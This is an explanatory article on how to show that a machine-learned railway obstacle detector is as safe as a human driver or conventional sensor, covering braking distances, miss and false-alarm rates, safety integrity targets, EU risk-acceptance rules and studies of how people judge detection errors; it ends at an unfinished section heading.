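# Showing that a machine-learned obstacle detector is as safe as a human or a conventional sensor

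## What does an obstacle detector do, and what is claimed when it is called as safe as what it replaces?

An obstacle detector monitors the space ahead of a moving vehicle and reports anything the vehicle might hit. On most railways the driver does this work, looking out of the cab and braking or sounding the horn. Elsewhere, for instance on factory floors, a conventional sensor does it, such as a laser scanner that follows rules written by an engineer. Developers of trains, cars, ships and aircraft now want to give the task to learned detectors, whose behaviour comes from example data instead of written rules.

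Before a learned detector may be responsible for safety, someone has to show that it is at least as safe as the person or sensor it replaces. This is the equivalence claim, and the person or sensor is the reference system, meaning an existing system with an accepted safety record. The claim covers only part of a driver's job. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, point out that a technical system takes over only a limited set of the driver's cognitive functions, and they regard obstacle detection as the most challenging of them.

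*Safe.trAIn*, a project page from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, sets out the grades of automation (GoA) for railways, from 0 to 4. At GoA 0 the driver drives on sight with no technical help, and at GoA 1 some automation assists the driver. At GoA 2 the train runs itself between stops, while the driver starts it and works the doors. At GoA 3 there is an attendant on board but no driver, and at GoA 4 there are no staff on board. The step from GoA 2 to GoA 3 is the one that matters for obstacle detection, because from GoA 3 upwards no driver watches the track. On the Waldenburg Railway, the first Swiss line to run at GoA 2 according to *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains* (Higgins, 2026), drivers still supervise the journey and can intervene. Running without a driver on open main lines is still experimental. *Tren fără mecanic, testat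 cu succes în Germania*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, describes a German test in which a Siemens Mireo train drove itself from the depot to its departure station while on-board sensors looked for obstacles. The report adds that commercial service will not follow at once.

### From the camera to the brake

A commuter train is running at 100 km/h towards a level crossing where a car has stalled. Three kinds of sensor can detect the car. A camera records an image, a lidar times the return of laser pulses, and a radar does the same with radio waves. Current rail systems rely mainly on cameras combined with machine learning, according to *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), which presents a set of annotated railway images and tests.

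The perception function then turns the sensor data into a description of the surroundings. One learned model may draw a box around the car and label it. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes another, from the safe.trAIn project, that marks which parts of a camera image are track.

In *Documentation of use cases for Perception system*, written for the European rail research programme, Thiyagarajan, Le Maguet and colleagues (2023) distinguish obstacles from other objects. A car waiting at a secured crossing is only an object and no reason to brake, but the same car is an obstacle if it is standing on the rails. They note that the industry has no agreed definition of an obstacle's size, and use a surface of 50 by 50 cm as seen from the train. The system also has to determine which track its train will take through the next set of points, using a digital map, the train's position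 and the images.

*Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) describes the space to be checked as a tube that follows the train's path and has the cross-section the train needs to pass. On a distant curve, a small error in the estimated distance to a car can wrongly place it inside or outside the tube. *The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (2021) reports a similar problem at close range, where poles and fences stood so near the track that small angular errors could produce false detections.

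If the car lies inside the tube, a processing module decides whether the train can pass at full speed, can pass slowly, or must stop. If the train must stop, the module sends a command to the automatic train protection, which applies the emergency brake. This last step uses established technology and has a very strict target. For the European Train Control System (ETCS), the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) gives a maximum rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or once in a billion hours, for the on-board equipment failing to command the brakes when it should. That figure assumes the incoming information is correct. If the detector has not reported the car, the train will not brake even if the protection equipment works perfectly. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) likewise write in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* that engineers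 can certify the reaction to an obstacle report by conventional methods, and that the difficulty lies in the report itself.

### What training leaves behind

A learned detector is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers collect images, and human annotators mark the cars, people and rails in them. A training program runs each image through the network, measures how far the output is from the annotators' marking, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the parameters and install the network on the train.

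The detector's code contains no rule for what a car looks like. The ability to recognize one is spread across the fitted parameters, so a reviewer who reads the code finds only arithmetic. The code can therefore be free of faults while the detector is unsafe. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, safety depends on the choice of training and validation data as well as on the software. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* singles out wrong labels, problems with synthetic images and a lack of robustness as especially critical for the track detector.

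Testers can always feed inputs to the finished detector and check its outputs without examining how it arrives at them. This input-output testing is the obvious check, but it is incomplete because it can miss rare events and conditions nobody thought to include.

Any test result also holds only for certain conditions. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions (route, speed, light, weather) in which the system is meant to work. Germany has had a specification for describing such domains in rail since May 2025. *Safe.trAIn*, a page by the German standards body DIN, lists it and one other specification among the project's results. The tests, the domain and the reasoning that connects them go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safe.trAIn partners built a safety case for a driverless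 regional train, but they validated the GoA 4 design in a virtual test field.

### How early is early enough

The distance a train needs to stop determines how far ahead the detector must see. A train that slows at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 100 km/h, which is 27.8 m/s, an assumed rate of 0.7 m/s² gives about 550 m. Two seconds for processing the images and deciding add another 56 m.

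For a real train the emergency figures are better. Jost (2023), in *Gammamodelle BR430*, lists brake data for the class 430, a commuter train of the Stuttgart S-Bahn. There, 0.7 m/s² is the rate for normal service braking above 50 km/h. The emergency brake achieves 0.93 m/s² between 100 and 80 km/h and from 0.95 to 1.06 m/s² below that, after a build-up time equivalent to 1.1 seconds of unbraked running. Wet rail reduces the rate by a factor of 0.89. Worked out speed band by speed band for level track, this gives:

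| Brake assumption at 100 km/h | Braking | Build-up and 2 s reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 0.7 m/s², no build-up | 551 m | 56 m | 607 m |
| Emergency brake, dry rail | 403 m | 86 m | 489 m |
| Emergency brake, wet rail | 453 m | 86 m | 539 m |
| Emergency brake, dry rail, strictest safety margin | 791 m | 86 m | 877 m |

The last row allows for brakes that perform worse than intended. ETCS does this by multiplying the nominal deceleration by a correction factor. At the strictest confidence level, the factor is 0.51 for a single 69 m unit and 0.78 for three coupled units, which have more independent brakes. Detecting an obstacle "in time" therefore means detecting it about 490 m away if the brakes work normally, or nearly 900 m away for almost complete assurance that the train will stop.

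Other trains need far more distance to stop. In a worked example from the European Railway Agency, a 600 m freight train at the same 100 km/h travels 2,189 m between the first prompt to the driver and standstill. The time allowed for the driver to respond accounts for about 660 m of this, and the equipment and brakes account for the remaining distance of roughly 1.5 km.

### Misses, false alarms and rates

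A miss, or false negative, occurs when an obstacle is present and the detector does not report it in time to act. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the detector reports an obstacle that is not there. A network of this kind typically scores each thing it finds, and developers choose the score at which the system reacts. Setting it lower reduces misses but increases false alarms, because the detector reports more of the distant and doubtful objects but also more shadows and bushes.

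False alarms have to be very rare because the track is nearly always empty. Suppose a camera delivers ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the software acts on each image separately. One false alarm in 10,000 images would mean three or four emergency stops every hour. Tagiew adds that on many main-line trains nobody can release the emergency brake until the train has stopped, so each false alarm delays traffic and may damage the vehicle.

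Misses call for a different count. An encounter is one occasion on which an obstacle is present and the detector is needed; safety engineers call it a demand. The share of encounters in which the detector fails is its probability of failure on demand. Multiplied by the number of encounters per hour, it gives the hazard rate, the number of dangerous failures per hour:

hazard rate = encounters per hour × probability of failure on demand

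The tolerable hazard rate is the highest hazard rate that an authority or standard allows. A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades of required dependability, each with its own range of tolerable hazard rates and prescribed development methods.

Gleirscher and colleagues work through a case for slow freight trains, with a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they associate with SIL 3. They assume two occasions in 24 hours on which an obstacle is present or the sensor data are degraded, and a detection module that fails on 0.16% of them. The resulting failure rate is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than a thousand times the tolerable rate. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, but its inputs multiply to the larger figure.) With two such occasions a day, a single detector would have to fail on no more than about one in 830,000 to meet the target. The frequency of these occasions is an assumption,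 and the calculated failure rate is proportional to it.

The same formula explains why driverless metros never needed the equivalence claim. Platform screen doors and secured tracks keep people and objects away from the train, so there are almost no encounters and the hazard rate is negligible even without a detector. Metros of this kind have run for decades. Main lines are open to walkers, cars, animals and falling trees, and Tagiew considers fencing them economically unjustifiable. Encounters therefore still occur, and with no driver looking out, the hazard rate can be kept low only if the detector has a low probability of failure on demand.

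### Three meanings of "as safe as"

Someone who calls a detector as safe as a driver may mean any of three things. The capability claim is that it detects obstacles as far away and as quickly as the driver does. The dependability claim is that it fails dangerously no more often. The outcome claim is that using it does not increase the number of people hurt.

The stalled car shows how these can differ. Suppose the driver notices it at 300 m, the median for a passenger car by day in German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji cite, and overlooks one such car in 1,000 (an invented figure, like the other uncited figures in this example). If he brakes on noticing the car at 300 m, the train still hits it at about 69 km/h, because it travels part of that distance while he reacts and the brakes build up. Tagiew cites a German standard that treats a collision above 40 km/h as fatal to the car's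 occupant. By that standard, the occupant dies even when the driver notices the car, unless the occupant gets out in time.

A detector that reports the car at 600 m but misses it one time in 100 fails ten times as often as the driver it replaces, so the dependability claim is false. It still stops the train short of the car in 990 cases out of 1,000, on dry rail with normal brakes, so the capability and outcome claims are true. A second detector reports the car at 300 m and misses it only one time in 2,000, so the capability and dependability claims are true. But if it raises a false alarm every day and the emergency stops throw standing passengers to the floor, more people may be hurt than before, which would make the outcome claim false.

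Capability and outcome also differ in practice. Tagiew and Balaji report an analysis of accident data from one undisclosed European region, in which drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and about 12% in all conditions. The first figure has a wide margin, from 16% to 40%. If it is roughly right, a detector could match drivers on outcome while seeing much less well than a good driver. The difficulty of the proof therefore depends on whether the developer chooses to show equal capability or equal outcomes.

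A railway can also make up for a weaker detector by running slower. The Siemens tram reliably detected a pram at just over 80 m, but its braking distance at 50 km/h was about 80 m, so it had almost no margin. The developers cut the speed near pedestrian crossings to 40 km/h, which reduced the braking distance to about 51 m, since braking distance grows with the square of speed.

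## Why should a learned detector have to match what it replaces?

A tram that slows down near crossings can make do with a weaker detector, so it is not obvious why the detector itself should have to equal the driver. The argument for parity has three premises:

1. Trains with drivers already expose people to a risk, and society accepts that risk.
2. A replacement for the driver should not raise it.
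3. The driver's lookout helps to keep the risk down, and the detector takes over the lookout.

If these hold and nothing else about the railway changes, the detector must keep lookout at least as well as the driver did. The partners in the safe.trAIn project aimed for a detector "overall as good as driver" and translated that into a probability of failure on demand of about 1%, as Marc Zeller of Siemens reported in the keynote *Safety Assurance of a Driverless Regional Train* (2025).

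A German ethics commission reached a similar rule for cars in 2017. According to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the commission held that licensing an automated system is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. Taken literally, that is slightly stricter than requiring parity.

### Do the premises hold?

Acceptance of the railway's present level of risk means only that the authorities and the public let the railway run at that level, not that everyone exposed to the risk has agreed to it. A passenger chooses to board a train, but someone who lives beyond a level crossing has little choice about using it. Harkin, in *Acceptance of Vulnerable Road Users towards Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, likewise calls the exposure of pedestrians and cyclists to automated vehicles largely unavoidable.

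That acceptance is based on past operation. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight people from the UK railway, including drivers, route designers and union safety staff. The drivers and designers considered a line safe if it had operated for a long time with few casualties. A learned detector has no such record, and comparing it with the driver is a way of relying on the existing one. But that record belongs to the whole railway, including its signallers, drains and rule books, so it does not show how much the driver's lookout alone contributes to safety.

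The level of accepted risk also depends on where and when it is measured. Koopman and Widen note that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times as high on the most dangerous class of road as on the safest. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on the SystemSafety mailing list, Koopman warns of companies that exploit such differences by comparing their own low-risk operation with a human average that includes high-risk conditions. A fair comparison for a train detector would test it and the driver or sensor it replaces on the same line, in the same season and with the same hours of darkness.

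The premise that a replacement should not raise the risk works best as a default, because societies accept added risk in return for a benefit, for instance when they open a new railway through a town. Under this default, anyone who wants to add risk has to justify it, preferably to the people who will bear it.

A driver's lookout reduces only part of the risk. In Tagiew and Balaji's accident data, drivers could avoid only about one collision in eight across all conditions. Some accidents can't be prevented by any lookout. At Stonehaven in Scotland, a train derailed when it ran onto debris from old earthworks, where a drain did not meet the design code. Hunter and colleagues think that detecting the debris early was impractical, so a detector could easily have matched the driver there without preventing the accident.

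The scope of the driver's task is also open to dispute. According to the safe.trAIn partners, German operating rules require the driver to protect the train from harm, including from trees, rocks and cars, which can injure passengers. The partners added detecting people on the track as a separate objective, and said the public would probably not accept driverless trains without it. A detector built only to meet the written duty could ignore a trespasser for whom a real driver would sound the horn. If the aim is to avoid raising the risk, the detector should be compared with what drivers actually do.

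### Is the human too low a bar?

If drivers can prevent so few collisions, a detector that only matches them will fail to prevent deaths that a better one could. Some evidence also suggests that the public expects more of machines than of human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues in which people found automated cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as a human driver, and broadly acceptable only if they were about a hundred times as safe.

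Part of this disagreement is about which human to use as the benchmark. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child walked away with minor injuries. Waymo presented the car's braking as evidence of its safety benefit, and the essay *Better Than Whom?* (Changing Lanes, 2026) grants that an ordinary driver would almost certainly have hit the child harder. But the robotaxi fell short of a careful professional, who would have slowed down on seeing the double-parked cars and the crossing guard, before any child appeared.

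Changing Lanes also acknowledges a drawback of using the professional driver as the standard. While a car that already beats the average driver waits for approval, people who may be drunk or exhausted keep driving in its place. The essay responds that this argument would justify any system that beats the average driver, however it behaves around children.

Railways avoid much of this dispute because their reference driver is a professional. Hunter and colleagues' interviewees described weeks or even months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam, before a driver may take a new route. The remaining objection is that human eyesight has limits that a sensor may not share. That seems a good reason to keep improving detectors after approval, but a weaker reason to refuse a detector that is as good as the driver, since refusing it would not prevent the driver's misses. Koopman, in *How Safe Is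 Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, likewise treats parity as a minimum that every system must reach, not as all that safety requires.

### Is it too high a bar?

The opposite complaint is that waiting costs lives. Its best-known version comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the US research institute RAND, in their report *The Enemy of Good*. They modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them:

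| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, against the average human driver | 10% safer | nearly perfect |
| Time until automated cars drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, because a larger fleet gathers experience faster. Waiting did not pay off in the long run in any of the futures. Kalra herself drew a cautious conclusion. A backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, she said, so the right moment probably lies somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND discloses that her husband was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles.)

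This argument opposes demanding perfection but not demanding parity, because it assumes cars that are better than the average human from the first day. An argument against parity would have to justify releasing cars that are worse than human drivers, in the expectation that later gains will outweigh the early deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017) raise the question of trading smaller short-term risks for larger long-term gains in the documentation of their model, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. Koopman and Widen object that such a trade imposes a definite risk on today's road users for a benefit that may never come. One writer quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares road trials with drug trials and says a drug trial would surely have been stopped after so many deaths. He admits the comparison is loose, but patients in a drug trial, unlike other road users,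 have at least consented.

The learning effect would also be weaker on rails. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, as the safe.trAIn partners point out, so a fleet in service would collect few examples of them.

On railways, waiting does a different kind of harm. A union safety worker told Hunter and colleagues that people who cannot take the train take the car, which raises the total risk that day. Driverless trains could relieve the shortage of drivers and allow more frequent services. If a line replaced 5,000 car trips a day, each 20 miles long, it would take 36.5 million miles of driving a year off the roads. At the UK rate that Koopman and Widen cite, one death per 192 million miles, that would prevent roughly one road death every five years. A detector worse than the driver could cause one extra death in the same period before the total rose. That allowance is small, and using it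 would mean exchanging deaths on the road for deaths on the track.

The other way to defend a weaker detector is to compensate for it elsewhere. This shows a gap in the argument for parity, which assumed that nothing else about the railway changes. But compensation can hide a loss of safety, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. They imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the human-driven fleet, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking and the computer driver makes matters worse. They cite an analysis by Goodall (2023), which estimated that early users of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than off.

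Better brakes are weak compensation for a worse detector, because the railway could have fitted the brakes and kept the driver. Running trains more slowly is more convincing, provided the railway would not have slowed trains with drivers anyway. A detector therefore does not strictly have to match what it replaces, but a railway that uses a worse one must also prove that the compensating measure makes up for the difference.

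### Equal on average, worse for some

A detector can miss as many people overall as the driver it replaces and still put some people at greater risk. In an invented example, there are 1,000 encounters with people on the track, 900 by day and 100 by night. The driver misses 9 people by day and 10 by night, while the detector misses 4 by day and 15 by night. Both miss 19 in total, but the detector is 50% more likely than the driver to miss someone at night.

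Koopman uses an extreme thought experiment to argue that an automated driving system could save 30,000 lives a year and still be unacceptable. In it, US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked school crossing, hit by an automated car that was speeding through a red light. He does not expect this to happen.

Automatic emergency braking in existing cars is a milder example, because it assists a driver rather than replacing one. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. On dark roads the effect is negligible, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. The institute also drove three 2023 models at a test dummy at 25 mph under different lighting, and Safety+Health reports that two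 of them hit it in most of the runs. According to road.cc, a Honda CR-V did not slow at all for reflective clothing, and a Mazda CX-5 failed to stop for reflective strips. This matters for railways because track workers wear such clothing so that drivers will see them.

Koopman would replace the single average with several limits, all of which a system must meet. For example, the average must be no worse than the human's, and no identifiable group may face a substantially higher risk. Once a system meets all the limits, he sees no reason to require perfection. This addresses the night-time example, but each group needs its own evidence, and encounters with any one group are rarer than encounters overall. If the groups are small enough, some group will always appear worse off by chance, so someone has to choose the groups in advance.

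### How people judge different misses

Missing a worker because of a reflective vest is an error no attentive driver would make. The psychologist Romy Müller ran three experiments on whether people hold such errors against a detector more than ordinary ones, reported in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025). Each experiment had 33 new participants, all laypeople, who viewed 48 sequences of ten railway images showing between one and 15 people near the tracks. Red ellipses marked the people an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the ellipses by hand, without using an AI.

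Participants learned from an instruction video that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. They then rated how well it had done its job, from 0 to 100, first for each image and then for the whole sequence, and explained their rating in writing. In the first experiment, the AI either found everyone, missed people who were hard to see (small, faint, partly hidden or in an odd posture), or missed people in plain sight.

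| First experiment | Mean ratings | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|
| Type of result | Everyone found 95.0; hard-to-see person missed 66.2; person in plain sight missed 53.9 | 0.87 |
| Position of a missed hard-to-see person | In the train's path within 40 m: 36.3; outside it beyond 80 m: 81.9 | 0.59 |
| Length of the miss | Two images 68.9; three or more 55.5 to 57.8 | 0.44 |
| People present, hard-to-see person missed | One 57.4; five to seven 75.9; eight or more 58.7 | 0.42 |
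| Way of asking, person in plain sight missed | Average of single images 69.0; whole sequence 53.9 | 0.69 |

Partial η² is the share of variation in ratings that a factor explains once other sources of variation are excluded. By convention, 0.14 or more is large, but designs like this one, in which every participant sees every condition, tend to give high values.

Any miss lowered the AI's score by about 29 points, and an inexplicable miss, where the person was in plain sight, lowered it by another 12. The largest difference, about 46 points, depended on where the missed person was, even though the video had told participants that the system could not take danger into account. Müller concludes that they judged collision avoidance, although she had asked about detection.

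The second experiment replaced the misses in plain sight with false alarms. These scored 78.8, against 65.3 for misses. Much of that difference came from misses of people in the train's path. Outside it, misses scored worse than false alarms only when the person was close. In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the rating from 71.5 to 65.1. That drop of 6 points is well below the 16 points that a false alarm alone had cost in the second. (The paper prints 21.2 for the latter, which is the distance from 100 and not from the rating for perfect detection.)

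Participants rated perfect detection at about 95 in all three experiments, however hard the people were to see. They started from full marks and subtracted for mistakes, so exceptional detection earned no extra credit. If the public judges the same way, a developer cannot expect a detector's long range to make up for failing to report someone right in front of the train.

The evidence for that is indirect, however. Müller's participants rated the AI's work but were not asked whether the train should be allowed to run. They also did not rate a human driver who had missed the same people, so the experiments cannot show whether the public forgives drivers more readily than machines. The 12-point penalty for missing people in plain sight is also hard to interpret. Hard-to-see people tended to be farther away, where a train might still have time to brake, and misses in plain sight often meant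 that the system had lost someone it had already found. Large groups more often included people in danger, which may explain the low ratings when eight or more people were present. Müller expects railway experts to judge differently from laypeople, perhaps giving even more weight to danger.

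## What do laws and standards require?

A driverless train needs a vehicle authorisation to run on a European main line. Tagiew and Balaji describe the legal requirements that follow from this. EU law requires all parts of the vehicle to be safely integrated. An obstacle detector would count as part of the on-board control and signalling equipment, and the technical rules for that equipment refer to a common method for assessing risk, which is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013).

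The regulation applies to any change to the railway that could affect safety, though it has no clause on cameras, neural networks or obstacles. It sets out how the party making the change, the "proposer", must show that the resulting risk is acceptable. The proposer is usually a manufacturer, a train operator or an infrastructure manager. It first judges whether the change is significant, based on its novelty, its complexity and the worst credible result of a failure. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, regard replacing the driver with a detector as undoubtedly significant. The proposer must then list the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable, and an independent assessment body checks the work. After that, the national safety authority may ask for further analysis only if it can demonstrate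 a substantial safety risk.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now. It leaves the safety components of trains to rail law and only obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing future rail rules.

### Three ways to accept a risk

The simplest way to show that a risk is acceptable is to follow a code of practice, a set of written rules that the rail industry widely recognises and that covers the hazard. A proposer who applies such rules correctly need not analyse the risk further. This option is not currently available for learned detectors. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that neither the railways nor any other industry has universally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning. The 2023 rail software standard EN 50716 mentions artificial intelligence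 but gives no guidance on when or how to use it.

The proposer can also compare the new system with a reference system, which must meet four conditions:

- It has proved in use that its safety level is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval in the country concerned.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It works under similar operational conditions.
- It works under similar environmental conditions.

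If the new system differs from the reference, the law requires the proposer to show that the new system "reaches at least the same safety level". If the proposer cannot show this, additional safety measures have to make up for the difference.

The remaining way is explicit risk estimation. The proposer estimates how often a hazard will lead to an accident and how severe the accident will be, and compares the result with a criterion. The European Commission's target for technical equipment is at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour if a failure can lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several. The target is at most 10⁻⁷ per operating hour if the accident typically affects very few people and kills at least one.

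The proposer chooses among these ways, and the assessment body may not impose one. A proposer who justifies a risk by comparison with a reference system does not also have to estimate it explicitly, so the two numerical targets do not apply. For a learned detector, the obvious reference system is the driver.

### Can a driver be the reference system?

Tagiew and Balaji argue that a driver can serve as the reference against which a detector is judged. Both work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), part of the Federal Railway Authority, though they state that their paper is not an official position. They go through the regulation clause by clause. The regulation requires only similar functions, so a detector does not have to reproduce everything a driver can do. Developers have to list the driver's functions and show how the technical system carries out each one it takes over.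 The outputs of the driver and the detector are plainly similar. For the inputs, the paper reports a consensus that ordinary colour cameras count as similar to the human eye. A detector that uses such cameras would then need only a fairly simple comparison with the driver's performance, function by function.

The regulation's definitions support this reading in one respect, since they do not restrict the comparison to machines. A "technical system" excludes human operators, but a reference system only has to be a "system", the description of which may include human elements.

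A camera and an eye both take in visible light, but this similarity matters less than it seems because a neural network and a driver process the image very differently. None of the four conditions concerns how a system fails, so a detector could qualify as similar and still make mistakes that no driver would make. The proposer would have to address those mistakes separately, because relying on a reference system includes identifying every deviation from it.

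This reading also affects developers who add a lidar or a radar, because neither has a human counterpart. Tagiew and Balaji conclude that a system whose inputs differ from a human's must show at least the same safety level through another reference system, a code of practice or explicit estimation. A better-equipped detector could therefore be harder to prove safe than one with only cameras.

The DZSF commissioned the ATO-Risk project to derive risk acceptance criteria for automated trains on German main lines. The project's 2021 plan, by contrast, assumed that many hazards would need explicit risk estimation because no codes of practice or reference systems existed for them. Under the plan, driverless metros were candidate reference systems only in exceptional cases. Thomas and Conrad agree that metros are not comparable enough, because metros run in a protected environment.

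In practice the two positions are similar, because both require finding out how often drivers fail. ATO-Risk also had to show that its requirements would not lower today's level of safety, so it treated trains at GoA 2, where a driver still watches the track, as reference systems and planned to include human reliability in assessing them. According to Tagiew and Balaji, ATO-Risk's final report contains a table of human error probabilities for different cases of obstacle detection.

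Rosić and colleagues also use the driver as the benchmark, but for a different reason. The basic aim of EU rail safety law is to preserve the existing level of safety, and the common safety targets for the network are based on past performance. A detector that takes over from the driver must therefore be at least as safe as the driver with regard to obstacles. They connect this requirement with the "globally at least equivalent" principle, known by its French abbreviation GAME. "Globally" refers to safety as a whole, so the principle would not rule out a detector that equals the driver on average but does worse at night.

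They also point out that EU law gives no method for determining the existing level of safety. Railways usually take it from accident records, which leave out most encounters because most end without harm. The 68 Serbian train drivers they surveyed reported 255 near misses with people and 53 collisions. Accident records also don't distinguish a driver who did not react from one who braked in time to make the collision less severe.

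The reference driver is therefore legally plausible but has no agreed numerical value. Thomas and Conrad show how much the value could vary. A simplistic assumption of one human error in 1,000 would set a comparatively high bar for a detector. They give this figure per hour, although a human error probability normally refers to one performance of a task. The accident data described earlier, in which drivers could avoid only about 28% of collisions in good visibility, would set a much lower bar. The two figures can both be true, because a driver can keep a lookout without error and still hit a car that came into view too late.

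The regulation does not settle which kind of figure to use. It defines risk by the frequency and severity of accidents, so "the same safety level" is most naturally read as a claim about outcomes. The targets of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ per hour concern dependability. The measurements that Tagiew and Balaji propose for the comparison, such as detection distance and reaction time, concern capability. A proposer who shows that a detector can spot obstacles as far away as a driver can therefore has evidence only about capability, not about dependability or outcomes.

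### How a risk analysis produces a number

ATO-Risk chose a table-based method from the German pre-standard DIN VDE V 0831-103, because Germany lacked the accident data for a full calculation. The analyst works through these steps:

1. Define the function, for example protecting the train from obstacles in its path, and the ways in which it can fail.
2. Choose the class of accident that a failure would cause, taking the train's speed into account.
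3. Give credit for barriers, meaning independent measures that could still prevent the accident or reduce the harm.
4. Read the tolerable hazard rate from a table.

For the stalled car on the level crossing, the analyst would ask whether the train might derail or only the people in the car would be in danger, how fast the train is running, and how well the crossing's own protection keeps cars off the track. Each answer can change the requirement, but it stays the same whether a neural network or an old-fashioned relay circuit performs the function.

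According to Thomas and Conrad, work of this kind has produced objectives from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. In the usual rail classification, SIL 1 means a failure rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, and SIL 3 means one between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The safe.trAIn project extended the analysis and settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand. Gleirscher and colleagues used 10⁻⁷ per hour for their slow freight train.

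These targets look incompatible, partly because most limit failures per hour, while safe.trAIn's limits failures per encounter. Dividing an hourly target by the number of encounters per hour converts it to a per-encounter target. The table does this for one encounter in 1,000 operating hours, an invented figure, and for one in 12 hours, which corresponds to the assumption in the freight example.

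| Target | Origin | Permitted misses at one encounter in 1,000 hours | Permitted misses at one encounter in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | Regulation, accident with many victims | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 83 million |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | Regulation, accident with few victims; freight example; upper limit of SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 830,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | Upper limit of SIL 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 8,300 |
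| 1% of encounters | safe.trAIn | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

On a line with one encounter in 1,000 hours, safe.trAIn's 1% target per encounter is as strict as the upper limit of SIL 1. On a line with an encounter every 12 hours, it is 83 times as lenient as that limit. A target per encounter is easier to test because the developer doesn't need to know how often obstacles occur. But on its own, it doesn't limit the number of accidents. If trespassing on a line increases tenfold, the detector is allowed to miss ten times as many people.

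Severity is another cause of disagreement, because the regulation requires the proposer to use the most credible unsafe consequence of the failure, and reasonable analysts can differ about what that is. A passenger train that hits a lorry may derail, which would call for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, whereas a collision with a single person on the track would call for 10⁻⁷.

They can also disagree about what "directly" means. The two targets apply where a failure can cause the accident without any other failure. Missing a fallen rock can cause an accident on its own, but when the detector misses a car on a protected crossing, a motorist or the crossing equipment has usually failed as well. In that case, the proposer may use a less demanding target after demonstrating that the other barriers preserve the same level of safety.

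The European Commission also allows a less demanding target for a specific hazard if the proposer can show that it maintains the existing level of safety in the country concerned. Today that level depends partly on the driver's lookout. A developer who cannot reach 10⁻⁷ per hour could therefore try to show that drivers do not reach it either. Conversely, a country may demand a stricter target to maintain its existing level of safety.

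The regulation requires that minor changes in the assumptions of an explicit risk estimate not lead to significantly different requirements. This is hard to satisfy for obstacle risks, because the permitted share of misses depends directly on how often obstacles appear, which is poorly known on most lines. The ATO-Risk plan cited earlier work on railway signalling in which uncertainty in only a few parameters made the result uncertain by more than a factor of ten. Since each SIL spans a factor of ten, the analysts could no longer tell which level applied. A table of categories makes two analysts more likely to reach the same answer, but it does not supply the missing data.

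Besides meeting the number, the proposer must control systematic faults by following processes from recognised standards. Systematic faults are built into a system and make it fail repeatedly under the same conditions, as would happen if a detector regularly overlooked people in reflective clothing. As long as the rail standards offer no suitable process for learned functions, this gap rules out codes of practice and also weakens explicit estimation. Standards for cars and aircraft are further advanced, and Thomas and Conrad expect the railways to adapt them in the coming years.

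This work is unfinished. In a European study, *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025) applied the regulation to three modules of a driverless train: one that drives the train, one that decides how to react to incidents, and one that stores and exchanges data. They left the perception module to another group in the same research programme, but warned that detection and reaction may belong to a single safety function and are hard to separate. Someone therefore has to combine the two analyses before either can give a final requirement, and Foreste and colleagues did not know whether anyone planned to do this.

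### Are the rail rules changing?
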